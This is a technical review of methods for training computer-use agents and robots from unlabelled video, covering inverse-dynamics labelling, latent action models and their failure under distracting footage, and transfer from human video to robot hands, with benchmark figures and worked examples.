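Because the labels were noisy, Lu and colleagues trained their agent in two stages. The first stage used the mined steps and a small number of exercises in locating items on a screen, 26 billion tokens in total. (Tokens are the small units into which a model divides text and images.) The second stage used 8 billion tokens of demonstrations that people had recorded. The researchers compared the agent with the same network trained only on the human demonstrations.

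The main test was OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop, where scripts check the results. With up to 20 actions per task, the agent trained on videos completed 14.1% of tasks on average over three runs. The comparison model completed 9.3%, and the original Qwen2.5-VL 4.5%. The paper's headline figure of 15.8% comes from a single run with up to 50 actions, in which the comparison model stayed at 9.3%. Lu and colleagues conclude that long tutorials taught the agent to use extra steps. The evidence is thin, since the agent solved 57 tasks in that run and between 49 and 53 in the runs with up to 20 actions.

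The gains varied by type of task. With 20 actions, the agent solved 12 or 13 of the 46 browser tasks, up from 8 without the videos, and 6 of the 15 email tasks, up from 2 or 3. Neither model solved more than 2 of the 46 spreadsheet tasks, even though "Excel tutorial" was one of the initial searches used to collect the videos. Training on half of the mined data scored 13.3% in the 50-action test, so the first half of the videos contributed more than the second.

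AgentNetBench, the other test, compares an agent's next action with acceptable actions at each point in 100 recorded tasks. The videos raised the score from 64.1% to 69.3%. But they lowered the agent's score for recognising that a task was finished from 59% to 24%, possibly because the mined steps include no action for declaring a task complete.

These gains can't be credited to the recovered clicks and keystrokes alone, because the agent also learned from explanations by GPT-5, a far stronger model. Lu and colleagues report no version trained without those explanations.

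### Larger collections and cleaner screenshots

Later work in 2026 mostly replaced the specially trained inverse models with large general-purpose ones. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started from the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and narrowed them to 4.16 million tutorials. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then listed the tasks, the actions and their times in each video, working in segments of up to four minutes. In a second pass, it located each action's target in full-resolution frames from the moment of the action and half a second before and after it. A manual check of 200 actions found over 95% of them accurate. Five raters from outside the project gave samples of the data 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for samples from VideoAgentTrek.

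The result was 124.5 million screenshots, about 80 times the number of steps in VideoAgentTrek. The gain on live desktop tasks was smaller than VideoAgentTrek's, although the models and test versions differ. Without the final stage of training on curated data, Xiong and colleagues' model completed 6.0% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, down from 16.4% before any of this training.

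Another line of work deals with screenshots that reveal where the click will land. Just before a click, the cursor is usually resting on the button. A model trained on such frames can learn to click wherever the cursor already is, which is useless when it has to find the button itself. Tutorial makers also use arrows and boxes to mark what they are about to click. Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *T2T Technical Report*, rejected videos with many such drawings. For each remaining action, they searched backward for the latest frame with the same layout, the target in view and the cursor somewhere else. If no frame met all three conditions, they kept the original frame and flagged it.

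A frame taken slightly too late causes a different error. Clicking a menu item closes the menu, so the item may already be gone, and a model asked to locate it will often guess from the usual layout. Xie and colleagues required the locating model to decide whether the target was present before they accepted its coordinates, and they ran further checks when its confidence was low. They dropped the click if they still couldn't confirm the target.

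Their pipeline produced 937,912 steps from 16,974 videos. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, on about 350,000 examples from this collection, without adding human demonstrations. Its accuracy at locating items in screenshots of professional software rose from 50.3% to 57.9%. On AgentNetBench the overall gain was small. Scores for clicks and typing fell slightly, and the score for keyboard shortcuts fell by ten points, though on only 30 examples.

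| Project and model | Test | Without the videos | With the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified, live desktop, 20 actions | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AgentNetBench, recorded steps | 64.1% | 69.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Mimo-VL-7B | OSWorld, live desktop | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Mimo-VL-7B | AndroidWorld, live phone | 23.3% | 31.9% |
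| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | AgentNetBench, recorded steps | 63.6% | 65.2% |

In the rows for Lu and Xiong, both columns include training on other, cleaner data. Xie and colleagues didn't test their model on live tasks, but on recorded phone tasks the videos raised the share of correct steps from 72.6% to 80.4%. About nine-tenths of that net gain came from scrolling. Training the original model instead on about 6,000 examples from the benchmark's own training set gave 84.1%, and using both sources gave 86.0%. A small amount of closely matched data therefore helped more than a much larger amount from YouTube, though adding the videos still improved the result.

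Inverse dynamics is now also used to train the agent itself. In *VideoAgentTrek* and *Watch and Learn* (2025), which infers one action from each pair of consecutive screens, the inverse model only supplies labels for another model. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) instead trains the future agent to infer the action between two screenshots, then fine-tunes it on full tasks. With the same fine-tuning data, more of this inverse-dynamics training steadily improved the results.

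### FDM-1 and continuous video

Standard Intelligence trained its inverse model on 40,000 hours of contractor-labelled screen recordings, about 260 times as much as VideoAgentTrek used to train its detector. It then used the model to label a collection of 11 million hours. The company trained FDM-1 on part of that collection but doesn't say how much.

The labeller uses masked diffusion. It starts with every action in a stretch of video blank and uses all the frames together to estimate how likely each possible action is at each blank position. It fills in the positions where it is most confident, then uses those answers to re-estimate the rest, and finishes in 16 rounds. The easy labels help with the ambiguous ones. For example, a visible paste can show that an earlier action was a copy.

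The company tried the more usual objective, similar to VPT's, and found that typos were extremely common. One likely reason is that separate guesses for neighbouring frames don't have to agree. Suppose a user typed K once, and the press is equally likely to have fallen in frame 10 or frame 11. If the labeller draws each frame's label separately, it will record two presses a quarter of the time and none another quarter of the time. Once the masked labeller has put the press in frame 10, the probability of another in frame 11 should drop to nearly zero.

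FDM-1 also needs a compact way to represent video. By the company's estimate, a vision-language model uses a million tokens for one minute of screen video at 30 frames per second. FDM-1's video encoder, the network that compresses frames into tokens, fits an hour and 40 minutes into the same number, or between five and six tokens per frame. Screen video is harder to compress than ordinary footage because the amount of detail varies so much, from a cursor crossing an empty desktop to a page of scrolling text. The company trained the encoder without labels on a prediction task, so that it could use its capacity where the detail was.

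The actions are key presses, key releases, scrolls and mouse movements. The model bins mouse movements much as VPT did, but first scales them to the size of the screen and uses 49 bins for each axis instead of 11. With each movement, FDM-1 also predicts where the next click will land, which helps it steer towards a target.

The company calls FDM-1 a "forward dynamics model", a name that usually means a world model. But FDM-1 predicts the next action rather than the next frame, so it is a policy trained by behavioural cloning. Xie and colleagues use the term in its usual sense, for a training task in which the model predicts how an action will change the interface.

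### Where inferred labels beat recorded ones

Standard Intelligence compared training on inferred labels with training on its contractors' recordings, using its own tests and 5,000 attempts per test at each stage of training. The model trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating interface elements and remembering symbols. It improved more slowly at typing and verbal memory, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. That is plausible, since a mouse movement sorted into a neighbouring bin still goes in roughly the right direction, while a single wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

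The comparison is incomplete because the contractor data ran out early and those training runs stopped sooner. Training on inferred labels may have worked better partly because the video was far more varied, which is the purpose of collecting it, but the result doesn't show that inferred labels are as accurate as recorded ones.

All of these tests are the company's own, and its announcement gives no score on OSWorld or any other public benchmark. It also shows FDM-1 shaping a gear in the 3D program Blender, finding a bug in a mock banking app and steering a car around a block in San Francisco with arrow keys. The model needed less than an hour of additional driving data to steer the car, but at the start of that fine-tuning it chose correctly between left, right and no key only 50% of the time.

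### Separate screenshots or continuous video

VideoAgentTrek's agent receives a written instruction, up to five recent screenshots and a text record of what it has done, then writes its reasoning and its next action. The agent starts from a model that already handles language, and each screenshot represents many seconds of video (the tutorials contain roughly one detected action every 10 to 20 seconds). This format suits tasks made of separate clicks, but it discards the mouse's path and the timing, so Standard Intelligence argues that such agents can't do continuous work like modelling in Blender.

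FDM-1 keeps the movement and the timing, but it doesn't write out reasoning and didn't start from a language model. It learned language mainly from transcripts in its training data. It is also sensitive to delay because the recordings contain none, so the company built its test machines to respond within 11 milliseconds. An agent that works from screenshots can wait for the next one.

Both formats lose some of what a tutorial teaches through speech. *Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) skips action recovery and trains a 9-billion-parameter model to watch a tutorial with sound, write guidance from it and then do the task. With up to three attempts per task, the model completed 50.0% of OSWorld-Verified. The same agent completed 45.6% when choosing among three attempts without tutorials and 46.4% with guidance from silent versions of the videos, so much of the benefit depended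 on the narration.

The baselines in that study also make VideoAgentTrek's results look dated. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model about the same size as the one Lu and colleagues used, completed 41.2% of OSWorld-Verified before any of this training, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 61.7%. Mined steps raised a weak model's score from 9.3% to 14.1%, which is little evidence of how much they would help models this capable.

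Less information is available about the continuous-video approach. SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) reports that the six-person company raised the money in April 2026 and plans to use it to train with far more computing power. The company had apparently not released a successor to FDM-1 by early December. Outside groups would struggle to repeat the work because few recordings of this kind are public. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers what it calls the largest open collection of expert desktop video, about 55 hours at 30 frames per second across 87 professional applications.

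## Learning from video when the actions cannot be read off

The methods in the last two sections need some footage with recorded actions before they can label the rest. For most web video no such footage exists, and sometimes there isn't even a defined set of actions to choose from, as in a YouTube video of a person slicing bread. Latent action models instead learn their own labels, which are small codes for what changed between two frames. A policy learns to predict these codes, and recorded actions are needed mainly at the end, to translate the codes into real controls. This works well when the agent causes nearly all the movement on screen. When other things move too, the codes tend to describe whatever changes the picture most.

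### From frames to codes to controls

Two networks train together. An encoder takes two successive frames and outputs a code, z. A decoder takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one:

$$\min_{\text{enc},\,\text{dec}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1}-o_{t+1}\rVert^2\right],\qquad z_t=\text{enc}(o_t,o_{t+1}),\quad \hat{o}_{t+1}=\text{dec}(o_t,z_t)$$

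The encoder does the job of an inverse dynamics model without ever training on a true action. The decoder is a simple world model.

The code has to be small. Otherwise the encoder could copy the whole second frame into it, and the decoder could reproduce that frame perfectly without either of them learning anything about actions. One common way to limit the code is vector quantisation, which keeps a short list of allowed codes and replaces the encoder's output with the nearest one. A code chosen from a list of eight can carry at most three bits. Since the decoder already has the first frame, those bits are best used to describe what changed, and in a simple game the player's button press explains most of that.

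The trained encoder then assigns a code to every pair of frames in the video, and a policy learns by behavioural cloning to predict the code from the current frame. The policy might now output code 5 whenever the agent faces a tree, but nothing connects code 5 to the attack button. Learning that connection requires a small set of recordings with real actions. The encoder computes codes for these recordings, and a small network learns which action goes with which code.

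Most later systems follow this recipe, according to *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026). The original method, LAPO, could also fine-tune the policy with reinforcement learning in the real environment.

### LAPO, Genie and LAPA

Schmidt and Jiang (2023) developed LAPO on the 16 Procgen games in *Learning to Act without Actions*. They used about 8 million frames of video of expert programs playing, with the actions removed. In most of the games, the codes fell into clusters that closely matched the real actions. With fewer than 256 labelled steps to translate the codes into real actions, the cloned policy played as well as an agent that had learned from scratch for 4 million steps. When the agent could also practise with rewards, it reached the expert's level within 4 million steps, while learning from scratch reached 44% of that level.

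These videos were much cleaner than YouTube videos, because a single expert played each game and the agent later saw the same kind of screen. The codes were still messier in games that show only the area around the player, because moving reveals new scenery that the code has to help the decoder draw. Schmidt and Jiang also point out that an action with a delayed effect gets its code late, because the code describes the visible effect. By the same logic, an action with no visible effect, such as Ctrl+C, would get no code of its own.

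Google DeepMind's *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to internet video. The model was trained on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games and allowed only eight action codes. The main aim was to build a world model that people could play. A user supplies a picture and picks a number from 0 to 7, and the model draws the next frame. The user can't know in advance what each number does, but the numbers kept their meanings from one picture to the next, so Bruce and colleagues compare learning them to learning the buttons on a new controller.

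Genie also tested its codes for imitation. Its encoder labelled videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a Procgen platform game that was almost certainly missing from the training footage. A policy trained to predict those codes needed only 200 expert samples to map them to real actions, and it then solved as many levels as a policy trained on the expert's real actions. This is good evidence that codes learned from web video carry over to a new game, though the training footage was all from platform games too.

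*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method, as LAPA, to robot arms. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters learned to predict codes from a picture and an instruction. Each code was a string of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, giving 4,096 possible codes. After pretraining on a large collection of robot videos without their action labels, and fine-tuning on 150 labelled demonstrations per task, the model scored an average of 50.1% on three real tabletop tasks. OpenVLA, a model of similar size trained on 970,000 demonstrations with their actions, averaged 43.9%. Each model made only 54 attempts, so the gap is equivalent to about three attempts. LAPA reached the right object more often but tended to close its gripper too early. Pretraining on videos of people instead of robots also gave better results than no pretraining.

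Ye and colleagues also compared the codes with VPT-style inferred labels. On a simulated block-pushing task with 1,000 labelled recordings, LAPA, which uses the codes, succeeded 62% of the time and the VPT-style model 44%. In a test with 7,000 labelled recordings, the two performed about equally on familiar objects (73% and 72%), and the VPT-style model did better on unfamiliar ones. The codes therefore seem to help most when labels are scarce.

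When Ye and colleagues trained on videos of people, some of the codes turned out to stand for camera movement.

### One bit for an agent and a cloud

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a video contains an agent and a cloud. At each step, the agent moves 4 pixels left or right and the cloud moves 40. Both directions are random and independent. The code holds one bit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the decoder predicts the two positions instead of a whole picture, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

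If the code contains no information about an object, the decoder's best prediction is that the object stays where it was. That prediction is always off by 4 pixels for the agent and 40 for the cloud.

| What the bit records | Agent's squared error | Cloud's squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 16 | 1,600 | 1,616 |
| The agent's direction | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| The cloud's direction | 16 | 0 | 16 |

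Using the single bit to record the cloud's direction lowers the loss to 16, and no other use of the bit does as well. A perfectly trained model therefore encodes the cloud's direction, and its code carries no information about the agent. Labelled examples can't fix this afterwards. With each code, the agent went left half the time and right half the time, so predicting the action from the code is no better than chance, however many examples there are.

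A second bit would record the agent's direction too, lowering the loss from 16 to 0. But if the video contained another cloud like the first, the second bit would record that cloud instead. Outdoor footage has leaves, traffic, passers-by and an unsteady camera, all of which could take up space in the code.

Real models usually compare pixels, so an object's size matters as well as how far it moves. Suppose the agent is a white square of 8 by 8 pixels on a black background and the cloud is a white block of 40 by 10. Where a pixel is equally likely to end up black or white, the best guess is grey, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The agent's two possible positions cover 128 pixels and give a total error of 32, while the cloud's cover 800 pixels and give 200. The cloud still produces more error than the agent, but by about 6 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. A tiny bird crossing the whole screen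 would produce less error than the agent.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves a general version for models with a linear encoder and decoder. Training such a model amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. Here the data are changes between frames, which mix the agent's effects with everything else that moves. The code captures the agent's effects if they vary most.

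### What distracting footage does to the codes

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on a simulated cheetah, hopper, walker and humanoid. They played natural videos in the background, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. For each task they collected 5,000 recordings and kept the action labels for 2 to 128 of them. LAPO did worse than simpler methods, such as cloning only the labelled recordings.

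The codes were checked with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to predict the true action from the code. A low probe error means that the action is somewhere in the code. Several changes to LAPO together reduced the error eightfold, including letting the encoder compare frames up to ten steps apart, dropping vector quantisation, and widening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The improved method, called LAOM, also predicts learned features of the next frame instead of its pixels. Yet the policy's return (its total reward) at most doubled, which made it only slightly better than plain cloning. Probe error doesn't measure how much else a code contains. A code with 8,192 numbers can describe both the agent and the clouds, and a policy that clones it has to predict both.

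Schmidt and Jiang found quantisation important, but Nikulin and colleagues found that it hurt even on clean video. The results may differ because Procgen has a few distinct buttons, while the simulated bodies have joints that can push with any force. The cloud example suggests that quantisation may also hurt on distracting footage because a tighter limit leaves less room for anything but the largest change.

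Using the labels earlier helped most. Controlling a real agent requires some labelled recordings anyway, to translate the codes into actions. Nikulin and colleagues also used them while the codes were being learned, by adding a penalty whenever a linear formula failed to predict the true action from the code. With labels for 2.5% of the data, this raised the return about fourfold on average, to 44% of what cloning achieves when every action is known. In the one-bit example, such a penalty would have to be large. If a penalty of λ applies whenever the bit doesn't reveal the agent's direction, the bit switches to encoding that direction only when λ exceeds 1,584.

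They also tested a case closer to web video, where the body on screen is rarely the agent's own. They learned codes from three of the bodies and transferred them to the fourth. Using labels early still helped, but the result was no better than behaviour cloning from scratch on the fourth body's labelled recordings. LAPA did gain from footage of other robots. Nikulin and colleagues would attribute this to cleaner video, since robot recordings usually have a static background.

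*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by splitting the change between frames into a part that comes from the action, with the surroundings held fixed, and a part that comes from the surroundings, with the agent held fixed. The decoder has to predict both, but the new surroundings appear only in the second frame, which only the encoder receives, so any information about them must pass through the code. For linear models, Lee and colleagues prove that the best possible code always depends on the future surroundings, provided these vary enough.

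They then looked for this leak in LAPA, using robot videos and edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movements. They gave the encoder the first frame of an original video and the second frame of its edited copy, then gave the decoder the original first frame and the resulting code. If the code described only the movement, the decoder should have drawn the original robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something close to the edited frame. Compared with the model's normal predictions, the squared error was roughly 5.4 times as high (a rise of 7.3 decibels) when they scored the picture against the original next frame, but only about 1.5 times as high (1.9 decibels) against the edited one. So LAPA's codes partly describe what the next frame looks like, as well as how the robot moved.

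### Keeping the background out of the code

The most direct fix is to stop scoring the background. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, propose MaskLAM, which uses SAM 2.1, an existing model that outlines objects in video. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM marks the agent's pixels in every later frame. The training loss then counts only those pixels:

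$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1}\rVert_1}\left\lVert M_{t+1}\odot(\hat{o}_{t+1}-o_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

Here M is 1 for pixels that belong to the agent and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the fraction divides by the number of agent pixels. In the one-bit example, multiplying by M removes the cloud's column from the table. Recording the cloud's direction now leaves a loss of 16 and recording the agent's leaves 0, so the encoder uses the bit for the agent's direction. It still receives the whole picture, so it can use a nearby cup or the ground under the agent's feet as a clue.

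MaskLAM's largest gains over LAPO came from two different benchmarks. On simulated robot-arm tasks, its probe error was 3.51 times lower (0.088 against 0.309). On a test like Nikulin and colleagues', its return was 4.97 times higher (37.8% of the expert's against 7.6%). Both results used perfect masks from the simulator, but SAM's masks did nearly as well (0.090 and 35.8%). The method also tolerated masks a few pixels too large or too small.

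LAOM with early labels still did better on the simulated bodies, with a return of 56.6%, even though its probe error was slightly higher than MaskLAM's. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes learned with real actions work better when the policy drifts into unfamiliar situations. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) also concludes that proxy measures of code quality are useful for rough screening but rank close competitors poorly. It found that plain LAPO is a strong baseline for robot learning, so results from deliberately distracting videos may exaggerate how badly LAPO does elsewhere.

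A mask can't remove every distraction, since camera shake moves the agent's own pixels too. In first-person footage, which includes most Minecraft video, a mask can also remove useful information. Turning the camera is one of the player's main actions, and it shows up as movement of the scenery. A mask that kept only the player's arm would exclude that movement from the loss.

*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses neither masks nor labels. Its method, Agent-State LAM, compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, the agent state, and both the encoder and the decoder work from these states. With compression alone, a state could record only a motionless background and be trivially easy to predict, so the training adds a matching test. Given a state, the model must pick out the frame it came from among nearby frames of the same video.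 The position of the arm helps with this, but the wallpaper and the robot's colour don't, because they are the same in all of those frames. A cloud that drifts without changing shape doesn't help much either, because the matching can pair features at different places in the picture.

Xie, Feng and colleagues compared the methods on the four simulated bodies with distracting backgrounds. They measured how much the background affects a code by freezing either the background's motion or the agent's and recording how much the code changed. The table gives averages over the four tasks, with returns normalised so that higher is better.

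| Method | Extra help while learning the codes | Background's share of the code's response | Return, all labels used to translate codes | Return, 32 labelled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 76% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LAOM | None | 40% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| MaskLAM | Masks of the agent | 19% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Agent-State LAM | None | 9% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| LAOM with early labels | 128,000 true actions | 25% | 0.57 | 0.41 |

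Agent-State LAM roughly matches the method that learned from 128,000 true actions, which weakens the earlier conclusion that codes need labels when the footage is distracting. The humanoid remains hard for every method. The best return on it, from Agent-State LAM, was only 0.22 with all labels and 0.06 with 32 recordings. The matching test also relies on the agent being the most distinctive thing that changes from frame to frame. In a video of a busy kitchen, a second cook's movements could be just as distinctive.

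Other remedies change what the decoder predicts or add a hint about the action. *LAFP* (2026) lists several, including language descriptions, differences between frames, and optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moved). It also reports that studies consistently find a large benefit from labelling around 10% of the data. *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy on both labelled demonstrations and unlabelled video, and predicts changes in image features and depth instead of whole frames.

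Lee and colleagues analysed a further remedy that uses two recordings of the same movement against different backgrounds. The encoder computes the code from one recording, and the decoder must use it to predict the next frame of the other. In the one-bit example, a code for the cloud in the first recording doesn't help predict the cloud in the second, so the loss stays at 1,616. A code for the agent lowers the loss slightly, to 1,600, so the encoder does better to encode the agent. Robot laboratories can film one movement from several cameras, but matched pairs are rare on the web.

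### When video alone reveals the actions

All of these remedies work only if the video contains enough information to recover the actions. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, examines when it does. The paper's example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing, either because the set is faulty or because somebody out of view is using a remote control. The video looks the same either way. Schur proves that footage of a single person's behaviour, however much there is, generally isn't enough to tell such explanations apart, because different combinations of actions and random events produce exactly the same video. LAPO worked with one expert per game probably because little in those games happens at random, so the player's action was the simplest explanation for most changes.

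The way out is to watch several people and know who is who. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the television is probably doing it. If it changes far more often for some viewers, their choices must be responsible. In symbols, for a demonstrator e in situation o,

$$p(o'\mid o,e)=\sum_{a=1}^{k} p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid o)$$

The left side is how often each next frame o′ follows for this person, as shown in the video. On the right, each action a has the same effect for everybody, and only the habits π differ. Schur proves that if the demonstrators vary enough, one can recover both the effects and the habits, up to the names of the actions. The method picks the explanation in which the actions' effects differ from one another as little as the data allow. If the effects also vary smoothly between situations, a small amount of labelled data is enough to name the actions.

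"Enough variety" is a demanding condition. Suppose the remote control always works, and one viewer presses the button 90% of the time and another 10%. The method would estimate that the button works 90% of the time, that the channel changes by itself 10% of the time, and that one viewer always presses while the other never does. These estimates fit the video perfectly but are wrong. To get the right answer, the data must include somebody who always presses and somebody who never does. With more actions, the condition still implies that, in every situation, some demonstrators never choose a given action.

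The proof also assumes that

- the number of possible actions is known, and there are at least as many demonstrators as actions;
- every clip carries its demonstrator's identity;
- the next frame depends only on the current observation and the action;
- the actions have the same effects for everybody, so a person's identity matters only through the choices they make.

Web video meets some of these conditions. A channel name is a reasonable proxy for the player's identity, and the number of buttons in a game is known. But players' settings, modifications and game versions differ, so the same press can have different effects on different channels. The method would then treat a difference in settings as a difference in behaviour.

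*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) gives another theoretical answer besides Schur's. It proves that adding an entropy term to LAPO's objective lets the method recover suitable representations of the actions, again under certain conditions.

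## Carrying what people do on video over to a robot

A robot can't directly copy a video of somebody unscrewing a bottle cap, because it has a different body, usually has a different view of the scene, and needs to know how hard to press, which a camera doesn't record. Roboticists call the mismatch between the two bodies the embodiment gap. Latent actions are one way to deal with this gap. Most of the large robot projects of 2025 and 2026 either estimated people's hand movements from video and used them as action labels, or trained a model to predict how a video continues and converted its predictions into robot commands. The best-documented gains come from first-person video recorded with head-mounted cameras, so they are weak evidence that YouTube videos would help as much.

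### What the picture leaves out

A person unscrews a cap by rolling it between the fingertips in short strokes. A two-fingered gripper has to turn its whole wrist, let go, turn back and grip again, so the rotation of the cap carries over but the path of the person's hand is of little use. A robot hand with five fingers can follow the person more closely, but its fingers differ from the person's in length and bend at different points, so the same joint angles put the fingertips in different places.

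A single camera also leaves distances uncertain, because an object twice as far away and twice as large produces the same picture. If software overestimates the distance to a mug 50 cm away by 10%, it places the mug 5 cm too far back, and the robot's fingers miss it. A hand passing in front of a mug can also look the same as a hand touching it.

A light grip and a firm grip on a glass jar look almost identical on video. One way to tell them apart is to record touch along with the first-person video, as *Ego2Real* (2026) does.

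### Web clips and head-mounted cameras

In first-person recordings, the hands are usually large, in view and busy with one task in a continuous shot. Some recordings also include exact hand positions. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded 829 hours of tabletop tasks with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint while it films, because no internet-scale dataset exists for skilled handwork.

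Web video is much messier. In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from an online collection already filtered for hands interacting with objects. Only 187 showed a meaningful interaction. Of those, 41 had the hand or object partly out of the picture, 29 had no activity or a cut in the middle, 14 had too much camera movement, and 20 failed for other reasons, half of them errors by the software that models the object's shape. That left 83 clips, or 4%, about 14 minutes of video out of five and a half hours. At that rate, getting 20,000 hours of usable clips would take roughly half a million hours of similarly filtered footage.

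### Hand motion as action labels

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project by NVIDIA and two American universities, is the clearest test of estimated hand motion. It pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, repair workshops and other places, including the EgoDex recordings. For most of the footage, existing software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on each hand.

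The wrist's position in the picture isn't a usable action label, because it also changes whenever the person's head turns. The team therefore combined the wrist's position relative to the camera with the camera's estimated movement, to get the wrist's pose W (position and orientation) in the room. The label is the pose at time t relative to the pose at the start of the movement:

$$\Delta W^{t}=(W^{0})^{-1}\,W^{t}$$

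This quantity means the same thing for a robot's arm. For the fingers, an optimisation procedure found the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best matched the person's hand without exceeding the joints' limits. The policy then learned to predict the wrist movements and finger angles from the picture and a written instruction. When the team trained it on wrist motion alone, robots often held tools too weakly or closed their hands too early.

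Two further stages used robot data. In the first, the policy trained on 344 tabletop tasks, using 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of recordings of a robot steered remotely by a person, all with the same camera arrangement. In the second, it trained on 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. The five test tasks also included pulling one card off a tight deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The full procedure improved the average success rate by 54% compared with the same network without pretraining.

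Zheng and colleagues also repeated the human pretraining with 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, this time leaving out the 344 tabletop tasks. They measured the squared error L in predicting hand movements in recordings kept out of training, and fitted

$$L=0.024-0.003\,\ln D$$

with an R² of 0.998. They define D as the number of hours, but the error would then reach zero at about 3,000 hours and turn negative after that, which is impossible. With D in thousands of hours, the formula gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, so that is presumably what they meant. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The step from 10,000 to 20,000 hours therefore helps only as much as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, at ten times the cost in video. The trend also has to flatten eventually, since it would reach zero at around three million hours.

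Results on the real robot improved as prediction error fell. The average task score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

The fully trained model could also learn a new task from a single robot demonstration plus 100 human ones for each object, which the team recorded with matching cameras. It folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed water bottles with 55%, while models that skipped either the human pretraining or the tabletop stage failed. The tabletop stage had included related movements, such as folding towels for the shirt task.

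### Why varied robot practice made human video useful

The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead started with a policy that already had a great deal of robot experience. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues used the company's π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They fine-tuned it on an even mix of robot recordings of a similar task and human recordings of the new one. People wearing head and wrist cameras recorded only 14 hours in total, repeating each task for the purpose. Kareer and colleagues contrast this footage with what one might find on YouTube.

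In each test, some part of the task appeared only in the human recordings.

| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | That colour matters | 57% | 78% |

The egg figures measure sorting accuracy with two cartons, so the policy without human video performed close to chance. The roughly twofold improvement the company headlines fits the spice rack and dresser tasks much better than the table task.

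The researchers then repeated the experiment with less varied robot pretraining. Adding human video didn't help when the model had no robot pretraining, or when the pretraining covered only a quarter of the usual variety of places and tasks. At three quarters it helped a lot, and adding data from other types of robot helped further. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that, without human video, the egg sorter stopped improving after about 60% of the robot pretraining dataset, while the version trained with human video kept improving.

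The gains from varied pretraining likely come from the network learning to ignore what kind of arm is in the picture. With little pretraining, its internal features for human and robot images formed separate clusters, which increasingly overlapped as the pretraining became more varied. This correlation doesn't prove that the overlap caused the gains.

Human video also had limits that more pretraining didn't remove. The team couldn't reliably estimate how far a person's hand was open, so the policy learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. On the table task, recordings from the target robot were far more useful than human video. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped, but less than the target robot's own, so human video behaved much like data from another type of robot.

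### DYNA-2 and a million hours

In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which it pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. DYNA-2 combines the two approaches. It is a world action model, a network that predicts future video and actions together (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*), and its action labels come from hand tracking.

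Dyna trained four versions, on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, with the same mix of sources in each. According to a gmagazine summary of its technical report, the company then fine-tuned each version on 14 tasks, with at most 10 hours of robot data per task.

| Human video in pretraining | Average score, 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
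| 1,000 hours | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 hours | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 hours | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 53% | 90% | 50% |

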